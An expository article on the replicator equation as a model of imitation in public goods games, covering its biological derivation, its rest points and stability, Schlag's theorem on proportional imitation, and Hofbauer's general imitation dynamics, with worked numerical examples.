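# The Replicator Equation as a Model of Cultural Imitation in Public Goods Games

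## The public goods game and the replicator equation, 1973 to 1990

The replicator equation is a differential equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour changes in large populations when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. Under the equation, a strategy (a fixed way of behaving) spreads when it earns more than the population average and becomes rarer when it earns less. Mathematicians brought the equation into the study of animal behaviour in the 1970s as a model of natural selection. Researchers now also apply it to people, and in particular to the public goods game, a simple model of the problem of paying for something that everybody can use whether or not they have paid.

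### The game

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) describes the traditional linear form of the game, in which each of N players has a fixed sum c. Cooperators put it into a common pool, and defectors keep it. The pool then grows by a factor r, which some papers, such as *Replicator population dynamics of group (n-agent) interactions* (2019), call the synergy factor. All N players, including the defectors, share the result equally.

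Suppose that k of a player's N − 1 co-players cooperate. If the player defects, the payoff is rck/N. If the player cooperates, the pool holds one more contribution, so the share rises to rc(k + 1)/N, but the player has paid c. Defecting therefore beats cooperating by

rck/N − [rc(k + 1)/N − c] = c(1 − r/N).

The number k has dropped out, so the loss from cooperating is the same whatever the others do. The reason is that each unit paid in brings only r/N back to the payer. When r is less than N, that is less than the unit cost. When r is also greater than 1, a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, since each cooperator ends up with (r − 1)c and each defector with nothing. The two conditions together, 1 < r < N, make the game a social dilemma. For five players with r = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these:

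| Co-players who pay | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The gap between one player's payoffs from defecting and cooperating, with the same co-players, is 0.4 in every row. Within a group, however, a defector earns c more than a cooperator, here 1, because both receive an equal share of the pool but only the cooperator contributes.

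In a common variant, only the other N − 1 players share a player's multiplied contribution. Without the return r/N, a cooperator earns c less than a defector with the same co-players, however large r is. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the two-player case, in which each person decides whether to give the other 15 dollars at a personal cost of 5. Each gains 10 dollars if both give and nothing if both refuse, but a player always earns 5 dollars more by refusing, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-person model of the conflict between private and joint interest.

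### From births and deaths to frequencies

Evolutionary game theory began in 1973, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species so often settle contests by display, without serious injury. Earlier explanations appealed to the good of the species (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025, *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*). Maynard Smith and Price showed that selection among individuals could produce the same restraint. They used the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy that earns more than any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it.

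The ESS is a test for a population already at rest and doesn't explain how the population gets there. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978), the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker noted that people were making claims about behaviour away from an ESS without a systematic model of how a population changes. They supplied one that starts from reproduction.

Let nᵢ be the number of individuals using strategy i, and let πᵢ be their expected payoff, the average over all the groups they might end up in. Suppose the payoff adds directly to the rate at which an individual leaves offspring, and that each offspring uses its parent's strategy. Let b be a baseline growth rate, the same for everyone, covering all births and deaths that have nothing to do with the game. Then

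dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ(b + πᵢ).

Adding up over all strategies, the total population n grows at the rate b + π̄, where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. The frequency of strategy i is xᵢ = nᵢ/n, and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus the growth rate of the bottom. So xᵢ grows at the rate (b + πᵢ) − (b + π̄), and

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

This is the replicator equation. The baseline has cancelled, so the frequencies follow the same path whether the population is growing, shrinking or constant. (The 2013 paper *Density games* considers the constant case, with a death rate that varies to hold the total fixed.) Anything else that changes everyone's payoff by the same amount also cancels.

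The equation is simpler with only two strategies. If x is the frequency of the first strategy, that strategy's payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x) times the gap between the two payoffs, so dx/dt equals x(1 − x) times that gap. For a given gap, change is slow when either strategy is rare and fastest when the population is evenly split.

Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983. They took the term from the biologist Richard Dawkins, for whom a replicator is anything that can give rise to an unlimited series of copies and comes in variants that affect how many copies get made. In *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, Sigmund (1984) found equations of this form in four fields that had arrived at them independently. Population geneticists had used one since the 1930s for the frequencies of gene variants. Chemists studying the origin of life used another for self-copying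 molecules in a stirred reactor, where a regulated outflow kept the total concentration constant. The ecologists' standard equations for competing species took the same form after a change of variables. The fourth field was the modelling of animal behaviour. Dawkins's definition doesn't mention birth, so a habit that passes from one person to another could satisfy it, although in all four fields something literally multiplies.

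### What the derivation assumes

In a finite population, the frequency xᵢ changes in jumps. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that treating it as a smooth function of time requires assuming that the population is infinitely large or that xᵢ is an average over many populations. The population must also be well-mixed, so that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Otherwise cooperators might meet cooperators more often than defectors do, and the two types would not face the same distribution of co-players.

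The replicator equation requires strategies to be inherited unchanged. Taylor and Jonker assumed haploid individuals, with a single set of chromosomes, that keep one strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring. Few animals with interesting social behaviour reproduce that way. In the 1984 survey, Sigmund conceded that the assumption looks unnatural. He defended it by arguing that the main features of the dynamics survive sexual reproduction in many important examples, and that too little was known about the genetics of behaviour to support a more elaborate model. The equation also cannot introduce new strategies. A strategy that starts at frequency zero stays there because it has no parents to produce the first offspring.

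The result also assumes that the baseline b is the same for every type, because otherwise b does not cancel out. Tarnita and Traulsen studied populations of limited size in which the baseline differs between types. In one of their examples, the effects that cooperators and defectors have on each other's growth form a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both types have a growth rate of 1 outside the game, cooperators die out, as the replicator equation predicts. If the cooperators' rate is raised to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the two types coexist, with cooperators making up about 18% of the population. In such cases no replicator equation can be written, because the frequencies of the types cannot be separated from the total numbers.

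### Cooperation in a group of five

The public goods game with N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1 shows the equation at work. Let x be the frequency of cooperators. In a very large, well-mixed population a player's four co-players include 4x cooperators on average, so a defector expects 3 × 4x/5 = 2.4x. A cooperator expects 0.4 less. The payoff gap is constant, and the equation for cooperation is

dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x).

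Under this equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), decays exponentially at rate 0.4. The ratio is 9 at 90% cooperation and 1/9 at 10%, so falling from 90% to 10% reduces it by a factor of 81, which takes ln 81/0.4, or about 11 time units. Falling from 10% to 1% takes about another 6. Cooperation approaches zero but never reaches it.

During those first 11 units, the population's average payoff, 2x, drops from 1.8 to 0.2. Selection favours the better-paid strategy at every moment, yet it makes everyone poorer. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, explains that an individual who switches to a better strategy may lower the payoffs of the people they meet, as happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

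Expected payoffs in the linear game increase linearly with x, so the five-player game has the same replicator equation as a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2.4 while the cooperator gets −0.4. Results for two-player games therefore also apply to the five-player game.

The details of the game affect the speed of the decline more than its direction. With r = 4.5, the payoff gap is 0.1 and the same decline takes 44 time units. In the variant where contributors get no share of their own contribution, the gap is 1 and the decline takes 4.4 time units.

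### Maynard Smith's version

The derivation above lets births and deaths happen continuously. Many animals breed in separate generations. If an individual of type i leaves b + πᵢ successors, with b now a baseline number large enough to keep the sum positive, then the type's frequency in the next generation is xᵢ(b + πᵢ)/(b + π̄). The change from one generation to the next is xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(b + π̄). Taylor and Jonker had this expression in 1978, with b = 1, for discrete generations. Maynard Smith introduced the corresponding differential equation in the 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*:

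dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(b + π̄).

This is the adjusted replicator equation. It divides each strategy's growth rate by average fitness, where fitness is the baseline plus the payoff. The same payoff advantage therefore produces slower growth when average fitness is higher.

In a single population the adjustment changes only the speed, as Sandholm (2007) observes in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Average fitness is a positive number that divides every strategy's growth rate, so the population passes through the same states in the same order. With b = 1 the five-player game takes about 22 time units to go from 90% cooperation to 10%, twice as long as before. Most of the delay comes early, when cooperators keep average fitness high. The fall from 90% to 50% takes 13.5 units, and the fall from 50% to 10% takes 8.4.

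Where two populations interact, the two versions of the equation can produce different paths, because each population has its own average payoff and the adjustment changes its speed by a different factor. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, show this with Dawkins's courtship game. Under the standard equation, the shares of faithful males and coy females circle forever around a balanced mixture, whereas under the adjusted one they spiral into it. Maynard Smith's question of which version is right therefore matters, and Traulsen and colleagues found that the answer depends on how individuals pass on or take up strategies.

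### Rest points and Nash equilibria

Economists had a notion of where play should end up, the Nash equilibrium, long before biologists took up game theory. A population is at a Nash equilibrium when no strategy, used or unused, would earn more than the strategies in use. The equilibrium is strict if any departure from it would earn less, which is possible only when everyone uses the same strategy.

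The dynamics have notions of their own. A rest point is a mixture at which the frequencies stop changing. It is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, attracting if populations that start nearby converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the links between the two vocabularies in four statements, which the field calls the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

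1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a population that starts with all strategies present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The proofs are short. At a Nash equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the average payoff, so their shares don't change. Near a strict Nash equilibrium, the common strategy earns more than every other, so the others become rarer. For the last two results, suppose a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some strategy would earn more than the average there and, by continuity, at nearby states. If present, that strategy would grow exponentially in this region, so the population could neither settle at the point nor stay near it.

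None of the four holds in reverse. The public goods game has two rest points, universal defection and universal cooperation. Universal defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, since a lone cooperator loses c(1 − r/N), and the population converges to it from any mixture. Universal cooperation is a rest point only because there are no defectors to reproduce. If even 1% of the population defects, cooperation starts to decline.

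Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an ESS is always asymptotically stable in the continuous equation, but an asymptotically stable equilibrium need not be an ESS. They built a game with three strategies and an adjustable payoff in which the equilibrium is an ESS only when that payoff is below 0, yet stays asymptotically stable up to 3. Between those values, a mixed group of newcomers can earn more on average than the residents, but its two types earn different amounts, so its composition shifts and the population circles back to the equilibrium. With discrete generations, even an ESS can be unstable, because the population can overshoot it and move further away with each cycle.

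### Rock-paper-scissors

The folk theorem describes where a population can come to rest, but it does not guarantee that the population will do so. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which it may not. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and the only Nash equilibrium is a mixture of one third each.

Suppose the payoff is w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a tie. Sigmund shows that when w = l, the product of the three frequencies stays constant over time. The population therefore circles the even mixture forever on a closed loop, moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. When w is greater than l, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal thirds. When w is less than l, the product falls and the population spirals outward. It stays near all rock for a while, then shifts quite abruptly to nearly all paper, and so on, with each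 pause longer than the last. Sandholm calls the three cases standard, good and bad rock-paper-scissors.

In the bad case, the Nash equilibrium still exists and is still a rest point, but it is useless as a prediction because every population that starts anywhere else with all three strategies present moves away from it. With four or more strategies, the motion can become chaotic. The cycle also occurs in nature. Males of the lizard *Uta stansburiana* guard one female closely, guard several loosely, or guard none and sneak matings, and each tactic beats one of the others. According to Sigmund, selection maintains all three tactics in the lizards, while a similar cycle among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* ends with one surviving strain.

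### People do not inherit their contributions

Biologists had a well-established theory by the 1980s, and economists began to borrow it towards the end of the decade. Sandholm reports that economists at first stayed close to the biologists' interpretation, in which populations of agents are genetically programmed to behave in particular ways. That interpretation is hard to believe for a public goods game among people, because it would mean that cooperation declines because defectors raise more children, who then also defect. People change what they pay into a common pool within their own lifetimes, often many times. Weibull accepts that selection may work through biological survival in extreme cases, but holds that people normally adapt through individual and social learning.

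In the replicator equation, a strategy's frequency changes in proportion both to the frequency itself and to the strategy's payoff advantage. A tendency among people to drift towards higher payoffs is not enough to justify the equation, because many other equations would also describe such a drift. In the biological model, reproduction produces both relationships. The number of new defectors is proportional to the number of existing ones because those are the parents, and it is proportional to payoff because payoff is the rate of producing offspring. When payoffs are sums of money, some process among people has to produce both relationships instead.

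Papers today usually name that process in a sentence. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede* (2026) applies the equation to a two-player game of trust, with agents imitating those whose strategies brought higher rewards. According to *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), the theory of public goods games made a major advance when researchers found that an equation made for biological evolution also describes people imitating their more successful peers. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) credits the same finding with much of the theory's success. When Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, they wrote that a fitter strategy might spread either because individuals have offspring who behave as they do or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. But they derived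 the equation only for the case of offspring, and no one derived it from copying until the 1990s.

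## The same equation derived from copying, 1990 to 1998

Two books described cultural change with equations before anyone derived the replicator equation from it. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled how habits and beliefs pass from parents to children, from other adults to children, and between people of the same generation. They gave each route its own probability of transmission, as an epidemiologist would for an infection. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added biases in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People may prefer one variant of a habit on its merits, follow the majority, or copy those who seem successful. In their simplest model of a preference between two variants, the frequency x of the favoured one rises by Bx(1 − x) per generation, where B is the strength of the bias.

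That expression has the same form as the two-strategy replicator equation, with B in place of the difference in payoffs. But the modeller chose the value of B. These models mostly contained no game, so the value of a habit did not depend on how many others had it. They also did not explain why the bias should be proportional to a difference in payoffs. A physicist and several economists explained this in the 1990s.

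### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose that each person keeps to one strategy and reconsiders it once per unit of time on average. Under a rule called proportional imitation, the person then compares their expected payoff with that of someone drawn at random from the population. If the other person's payoff is higher, the first person adopts the other's strategy with probability s times the difference, where s is a constant small enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1. Otherwise, the first person keeps their current strategy.

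Take two strategies, i and j. A fraction xⱼ of the population uses j, and each of these people observes a user of i with probability xᵢ. If i earns more than j, the flow of people from j to i is therefore

xⱼ × xᵢ × s(πᵢ − πⱼ),

and nobody moves the other way. If i earns less, nobody moves from j to i, and the flow from i to j is xᵢ × xⱼ × s(πⱼ − πᵢ). Inflow minus outflow comes to s xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) in both cases. Adding up over all strategies j gives

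dxᵢ/dt = s xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = s xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

The last step holds because the frequencies add up to 1 and Σⱼ xⱼπⱼ is the average payoff π̄. The constant s only sets the speed, so measuring time in units of 1/s removes it and leaves the replicator equation.

In the copying derivation, a common strategy gains many new users because many people see it, whereas in the biological derivation it gains them because many parents pass it on. The population's average payoff appears only when one adds up all the comparisons between pairs. Nobody in the model knows that average or compares themselves with it.

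In the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, payoffs range from −0.4 to 2.4, so s can safely be as high as 1/2.8. A defector's expected payoff is always 0.4 higher than a cooperator's. At that value of s, a cooperator who observes a defector therefore switches with probability 0.4/2.8, or one in seven. When half the population cooperates, a quarter of all observations are of a defector by a cooperator, so about 3.6% of the population switches to defection per unit of time, and no one switches back. Cooperation takes about 31 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%, during which the average person observes 31 others.

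### Other rules that give the same equation

In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, the physicist Dirk Helbing dates the proportional imitation rule to his own 1992 paper. He had been working on a broader model of how people change their behaviour when they meet. In *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, a person may imitate the other, avoid doing what the other does, or compromise on a third behaviour. The replicator equation follows only if avoidance and compromise are absent and people imitate in proportion to the expected gain.

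The economists Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull approached the question from game theory in work that circulated from 1993. According to Ania's *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (2005), their *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996) showed that a very large population follows the replicator equation if its members observe others at random and copy those who do better. Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) sets out the models, which separate how often people reconsider from whom they then copy.

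In one of them, people who reconsider their strategy copy the first person they meet, regardless of that person's payoff. Payoffs matter only because people with low payoffs reconsider more often. If the rate of reconsidering falls linearly as the payoff rises, the result is again the replicator equation. Strategies with low payoffs lose users faster, and the people who leave are distributed across all strategies in proportion to how common each one is.

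In another derivation, people compare payoffs with some error and switch to the other person's strategy whenever that person seems to earn more. Suppose the error in the perceived difference is equally likely to take any value in a range wide enough to cover every possible true difference. Then the probability of switching rises linearly with the true difference, which again gives the replicator equation. For other kinds of error, the equation holds only approximately, near a mixture in which all strategies are present and earn the same payoff.

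Another model leads to the adjusted replicator equation. Everyone reconsiders at the same rate and picks strategy i with a probability proportional to xᵢ(b + πᵢ), perhaps because people with higher payoffs are more conspicuous. Dividing by b + π̄ makes these probabilities add up to 1, and strategy i then grows at the rate (πᵢ − π̄)/(b + π̄). Sandholm describes a search that works this way when b is zero and all payoffs are positive. A person draws someone at random, copies them with a probability proportional to their payoff, and draws again if they don't copy. Both the standard and the adjusted equation therefore have a cultural derivation as well as a biological one.

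According to Schlag's *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), Antonio Cabrales used proportional imitation in 1993 and justified it by the cost of switching. If that cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and people switch whenever the gain exceeds it, then doubling the gain doubles the chance that they switch.

Such different rules agree because only the difference between the two opposing flows matters. Helbing gives a general form, in which a person copies at a rate of

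C + λ × (the other's payoff) − (1 − λ) × (own payoff),

with C large enough to keep the rate from going negative. Every value of λ leads to the replicator equation. At λ = 0 people respond only to their own payoff, as in the model of dissatisfaction, and at λ = 1 only to the other's. People who follow these rules sometimes copy someone who earns less, but the reverse switch is more frequent by exactly the right amount. The linearity is essential, since copying rules that are nonlinear in the payoff difference, such as the Fermi rule, lead to other equations, as *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* shows.

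### Why "imitate if better" fails

Helbing, Björnerstedt, Weibull and Cabrales each began with a rule and worked out its effect on a population. The economist Karl Schlag asked which rule a person with very little information would have reason to choose.

In Schlag's model, everyone in a finite population chooses an action in each round and receives a random payoff. Each action's payoff distribution stays the same from round to round, but people know only the lowest and highest possible payoffs, m and M. (Economists call this a multi-armed bandit.) After each round, a person sees one other person's action and the payoff it just gave. Nobody remembers earlier rounds, and within any pair, each person is equally likely to observe the other. A rule gives the probability of each next action based on the person's own action and payoff and the ones they observed.

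Schlag calls a rule *improving* if it never lowers a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions are and whatever the others are doing. The expectation is for someone equally likely to be in any population member's position. Schlag (1994), an earlier version of *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, adds that this person ignores the possibility that others will also change. Equivalently, a rule is improving if the average expected payoff never falls when everyone uses it. "Never switch" is trivially improving. "Always switch to the observed action" is also improving, because under symmetric observation it only reshuffles people among the actions.

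A more promising rule is "imitate if better", under which people copy anyone who has just earned more than they have. Suppose action A always yields 1, while B yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for a mean payoff of 4. A user of A who observes a user of B switches with probability 0.4, the chance that B has just yielded 10. A user of B who observes a user of A switches with probability 0.6, the chance that B has just yielded 0. B therefore loses people to A faster than it gains them. The frequency x of A follows dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x) and rises from 10% to 90% in about 22 units of time, while the average payoff falls from 3.7 to 1.3.

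The problem with "imitate if better" is that it responds to how often one action beats the other, but not by how much. Proportional imitation takes the size of the gain into account. Payoffs here run from 0 to 10, so let s be 1/10. A user of A who sees a payoff of 10 would gain 9 and switches with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A user of B who received 0 and sees a payoff of 1 would gain 1 and switches with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The net movement is 0.30 towards B, exactly a tenth of the difference between the means.

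Schlag shows that "imitate if better" does not lower expected payoffs if the random part of the payoff has the same distribution for every action. It would be the best rule if people could see expected payoffs.

### Schlag's theorem

The theorem identifies all the improving rules. Its first condition is that a person either keeps their current action or copies the other person's. An action that neither of them used might always yield the minimum payoff, and nothing the person has seen can rule this out.

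For any two actions A and B, users of A observe users of B as often as the reverse. Average payoffs therefore rise if users of the worse action are more likely to switch than users of the better one. An improving rule must satisfy this condition, at least weakly, for every pair of actions, since any pair might be the only two in use.

The difficulty is that the condition concerns expected payoffs, whereas people see single ones. Let G(u, v) be the net probability of switching from A to B when the user of A has just earned u and the user of B has just earned v. That is the probability that the first would copy the second, minus the probability that the second would copy the first. Suppose A always pays u, while B pays a lower amount v with probability p and a higher amount w with probability 1 − p. The expected net switching towards B is

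pG(u, v) + (1 − p)G(u, w).

This must not be negative when B has the higher mean, and must not be positive when B has the lower one. The two means are equal when p = (w − u)/(w − v), and at that point the expression has to be exactly zero. Putting in this value of p and rearranging gives

G(u, v)/(v − u) = G(u, w)/(w − u).

Net switching per unit of payoff difference is thus the same for gains and losses of any size. Swapping the roles of A and B shows that it doesn't depend on u either. So G(u, v) = s(v − u) for some nonnegative constant s, which may differ between pairs of actions.

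Every copying rule of this form is also improving. With a linear G, the expected net switching from A to B is s times the difference between their expected payoffs, regardless of how widely individual payoffs vary around their means. With a nonlinear G, net switching also depends on that variation, and one can construct two actions for which people switch, on balance, to the one with the lower expected payoff. Under "imitate if better", G jumps from −1 to 1 when the other person's payoff exceeds one's own, and the example with A and B relies on that jump.

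Among the improving rules, one with a larger s is better in every situation, because the expected gain from each pair of actions is proportional to s(πB − πA)². One factor of the payoff difference measures the net number of people who switch, and the other measures how much each of them gains. But G cannot exceed 1 even when one person has earned m and the other M, so s cannot exceed 1/(M − m). If payoffs had no known limits, the only improving rules would be those that leave the average payoff unchanged.

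Several rules raise expected payoffs at the maximum rate. Under one of them, a person ignores the other's payoff and copies with probability (M − u)/(M − m), where u is their own payoff. In the example, users of A would then copy users of B with probability 0.9, and users of B would copy users of A with probability 0.6. The net movement is still 0.30, but it takes far more switching. Proportional imitation is the only one of these rules under which no one copies a person who earned less. It also requires the least switching and makes the next round's average payoff the least variable. Schlag uses these properties to break the tie and calls proportional imitation the best rule.

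When everyone uses the best rule, the frequency of action i changes by xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(M − m) per round, which is the replicator equation in discrete steps. Schlag proves that over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population will almost certainly stay arbitrarily close to this path. Researchers took up the behavior of smaller populations as a separate subject in the 2000s.

Schlag outlines an evolutionary argument, made with Björnerstedt, that supports the same class of rules. "Imitate if better" can lead most of a population to choose action A even when action B has the higher payoff. A few newcomers who always choose B will then earn more and multiply. If the population instead follows an improving rule that responds to payoffs at all, such newcomers gain little, because the population finds the better action before they become numerous.

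This recommendation is stronger the less people know. Someone with an idea of which payoffs are likely may prefer a rule that does badly only in unlikely situations, and people with full information would choose the best action immediately. Schlag reports that once people can observe two others, no single rule is best in every situation.

In a game, payoffs also change when other players change their behaviour. Schlag extends the theorem to two populations whose members play against each other, but judges a rule by whether it improves payoffs against the opponents' current behaviour. In the five-player public goods example, a cooperator who switches to defection gains 0.4 if the others do not change, but lowers the payoff of each of the other four by 0.6. The average payoff therefore falls as cooperation declines, even when everyone follows the best rule.

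### The biological and the cultural reading

The terms of the equation have a different meaning in each derivation.

| Term | Biological reading | Cultural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of individuals born with the strategy | Share of people now using the strategy |
| Payoff | Contribution to the rate of leaving offspring | Earnings, or some other success that people can compare |
| Growth rate | Births minus deaths per user, relative to the whole population | People taking up the strategy minus people giving it up, per user |
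| Inheritance | Offspring have their parent's strategy | The copier takes over the observed person's strategy |
| Mutation | A genetic change gives an offspring a new strategy | Someone experiments, or a newcomer picks a strategy at random |

If strategies spread by copying, the replicator equation no longer needs several assumptions that are hard to accept when applied to people. Behaviour can change without anyone dying or having children, and in Weibull's textbook the players live forever. The model also doesn't need asexual reproduction or a baseline growth rate. The population stays the same size because each switch only moves one person from one strategy to another.

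These copying rules require people to see what others do and, under proportional imitation, what they earn. Schlag contrasts the theory with a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which people copy to avoid searching for themselves and cannot observe payoffs. Under the rule based on dissatisfaction, people don't need to know what others earn, but they still need to see their strategies. This is easy enough when the strategy is simply whether to pay into a pool, but harder when it is a plan for many different circumstances.

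Both people must also judge payoffs by the same standard. Helbing considers imitation between social groups implausible where the groups judge success differently. Experiments can test whether people copy in this way at all. In an early one by Malawski, which Schlag cites, over 30% switched to actions other than the one they had just observed.

In the cultural reading, mutation, or experimenting, brings back lost strategies and also affects whether a convention forms. In one of Helbing's examples, two pedestrians walking towards each other can avoid a collision if both step to their right or both to their left. The two sides are equally good, but pedestrians do better by choosing the side most people choose. If people rarely experiment, imitation turns a small initial majority into a convention. The population stays evenly divided if the rate of experimenting exceeds a quarter of the advantage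 of matching (with one encounter per unit of time).

The biological and copying versions of the equation differ when luck affects all users of a strategy at once. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) derives the equation both ways and then adds such shocks, for example a change in the law that lowers the payoff of one strategy. Suppose two types are equally common, and the first either grows by half or shrinks by half, with equal chances, while the second stays constant. The first type's frequency becomes either 60% or 33%, an average of about 47%. When people copy instead, the same shocks move the frequency up or down by equal amounts, so the average stays at 50%. The biological version of Cabrales's equation contains an extra term for this effect. The term doesn't change the article's main finding that strategies that are always worse than some alternative become rare as long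 as shocks and mutation rates are small. Cabrales still takes it as a warning that choices of interpretation that are harmless without randomness can matter when there is some.

### Learning without copying

People can also learn from their own experience alone. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) used a theory developed in the 1950s by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, in which people repeat actions that have been rewarded. In John Cross's version, a single player chooses strategy i with probability qᵢ, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After using strategy i and earning u, the player raises qᵢ by du(1 − qᵢ), where d is a small step size, and lowers every other probability qⱼ by duqⱼ. With d = 0.1, for example, a player who chose a strategy with probability 0.5 and earned 0.6 will choose it next time with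 probability 0.53.

The player uses strategy i with probability qᵢ, which on average adds dqᵢπᵢ(1 − qᵢ) to qᵢ. Using any other strategy j, which happens with probability qⱼ, subtracts dqⱼπⱼqᵢ on average. The expected change is therefore

dqᵢ[πᵢ(1 − qᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼπⱼ] = dqᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where π̄ is now the player's own average payoff. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the learning path converges to the replicator equation. The variable in it, however, is one person's inclination to choose a strategy, where the other two derivations have a share of the population. The player observes nobody else's actions or earnings.

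A population of such learners need not follow the replicator equation as a whole. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) let the population's members differ in their inclinations. They therefore had to track the distribution of inclinations, and they derived a more complicated equation that has the replicator equation as a special case.

Finding that a group's behaviour follows the replicator equation isn't enough to show whether people are copying those who earn more, giving up strategies that disappoint them or repeating what has worked for themselves. Larger time steps can reveal differences between these processes. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three established models, including one of competition within a species and one of proportional imitation. All three lead to the replicator equation as the time step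 shrinks to zero, but with finite steps they behave very differently even in the simplest games.

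## Hofbauer's general theory of imitation rules, 1995 to 2003

Schlag's theorem gives people a reason to copy in proportion to payoff differences, but they may instead ignore small differences, or copy anyone who earns even slightly more. In 1995 the mathematician Josef Hofbauer began to work out which results about the replicator equation still hold when the copying rule can take almost any form. Hofbauer and Sigmund presented the theory in a 1998 textbook and again in their 2003 survey.

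### The general model

Let f(u, v) be the rate at which a person who earns v takes over the strategy of an observed person who earns u. Everyone follows the same f, and the payoffs are expected payoffs. The flow of people from strategy j to strategy i is then xⱼxᵢ f(πᵢ, πⱼ). Subtracting the opposite flow and adding up over all j gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[f(πᵢ, πⱼ) − f(πⱼ, πᵢ)].

Some rules depend only on the payoff difference between two strategies. If ψ(z) is the net rate of switching to a strategy that earns z more, the equation becomes dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ψ(πᵢ − πⱼ). Proportional imitation makes ψ linear, which gives the replicator equation, while the Fermi rule makes it nonlinear.

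Other rules depend on only one of the two payoffs. Suppose people copy at a rate h(u), where u is the observed person's payoff and h is an increasing function. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[h(πᵢ) − h̄],

where h̄ is the population average of h. This is the replicator equation with h(π) in place of π. The same equation follows if people look only at their own payoff v and copy at the rate C − h(v), with C a large enough constant. A curve that flattens out at high payoffs would describe people who are impressed by the step from 1 to 2 dollars but hardly notice the step from 101 to 102.

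### Beating the median

Under "imitate the better", f is 1 if the observed person earns more and 0 if they earn less. This rule could lead people to the worse action when they compared single payoffs. Here they compare expected payoffs, so every switch is to a strategy that currently earns more on average. The textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* derives a strategy's growth rate as the share of people who earn less than its users minus the share who earn more. A strategy therefore grows when its payoff is above the population's median, rather than above the mean as in the replicator equation.

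Suppose that 55% of a population earn 0, 25% earn 2 and 20% earn 20. The mean is 4.5, so the strategy that earns 2 becomes rarer under the replicator equation. Under "imitate the better", however, it grows at the rate 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, because its users meet more people who earn 0 than people who earn 20. The growth rates of the strategies that earn 0 and 20 are −0.45 and 0.80.

Only the ranking of payoffs matters under this rule. While the ranking stays the same, the population follows the replicator equation of a different game, in which each strategy earns 1 against any lower-ranked strategy and −1 against any higher-ranked one. When two strategies swap ranks, the population's direction of movement changes abruptly.

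### Three kinds of monotonicity

To compare so many rules, game theorists sort them by how growth rates relate to payoffs. Let gᵢ be the growth rate of strategy i, so that dxᵢ/dt = xᵢgᵢ. A dynamic is *payoff-monotonic* if strategies that earn more always grow faster:

gᵢ > gⱼ exactly when πᵢ > πⱼ.

All the rules described so far have this property if ψ and h are increasing, and "imitate the better" has it too. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, this property is enough for the whole folk theorem. The proofs for the replicator equation carry over almost unchanged because they rely on the order of the growth rates, not their size.

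They also report Ross Cressman's 1997 result that, near a rest point, the linear approximation of a smooth payoff-monotonic dynamic is a constant multiple of the replicator equation's. Under mild conditions on the rule, an ESS therefore remains asymptotically stable except in degenerate cases.

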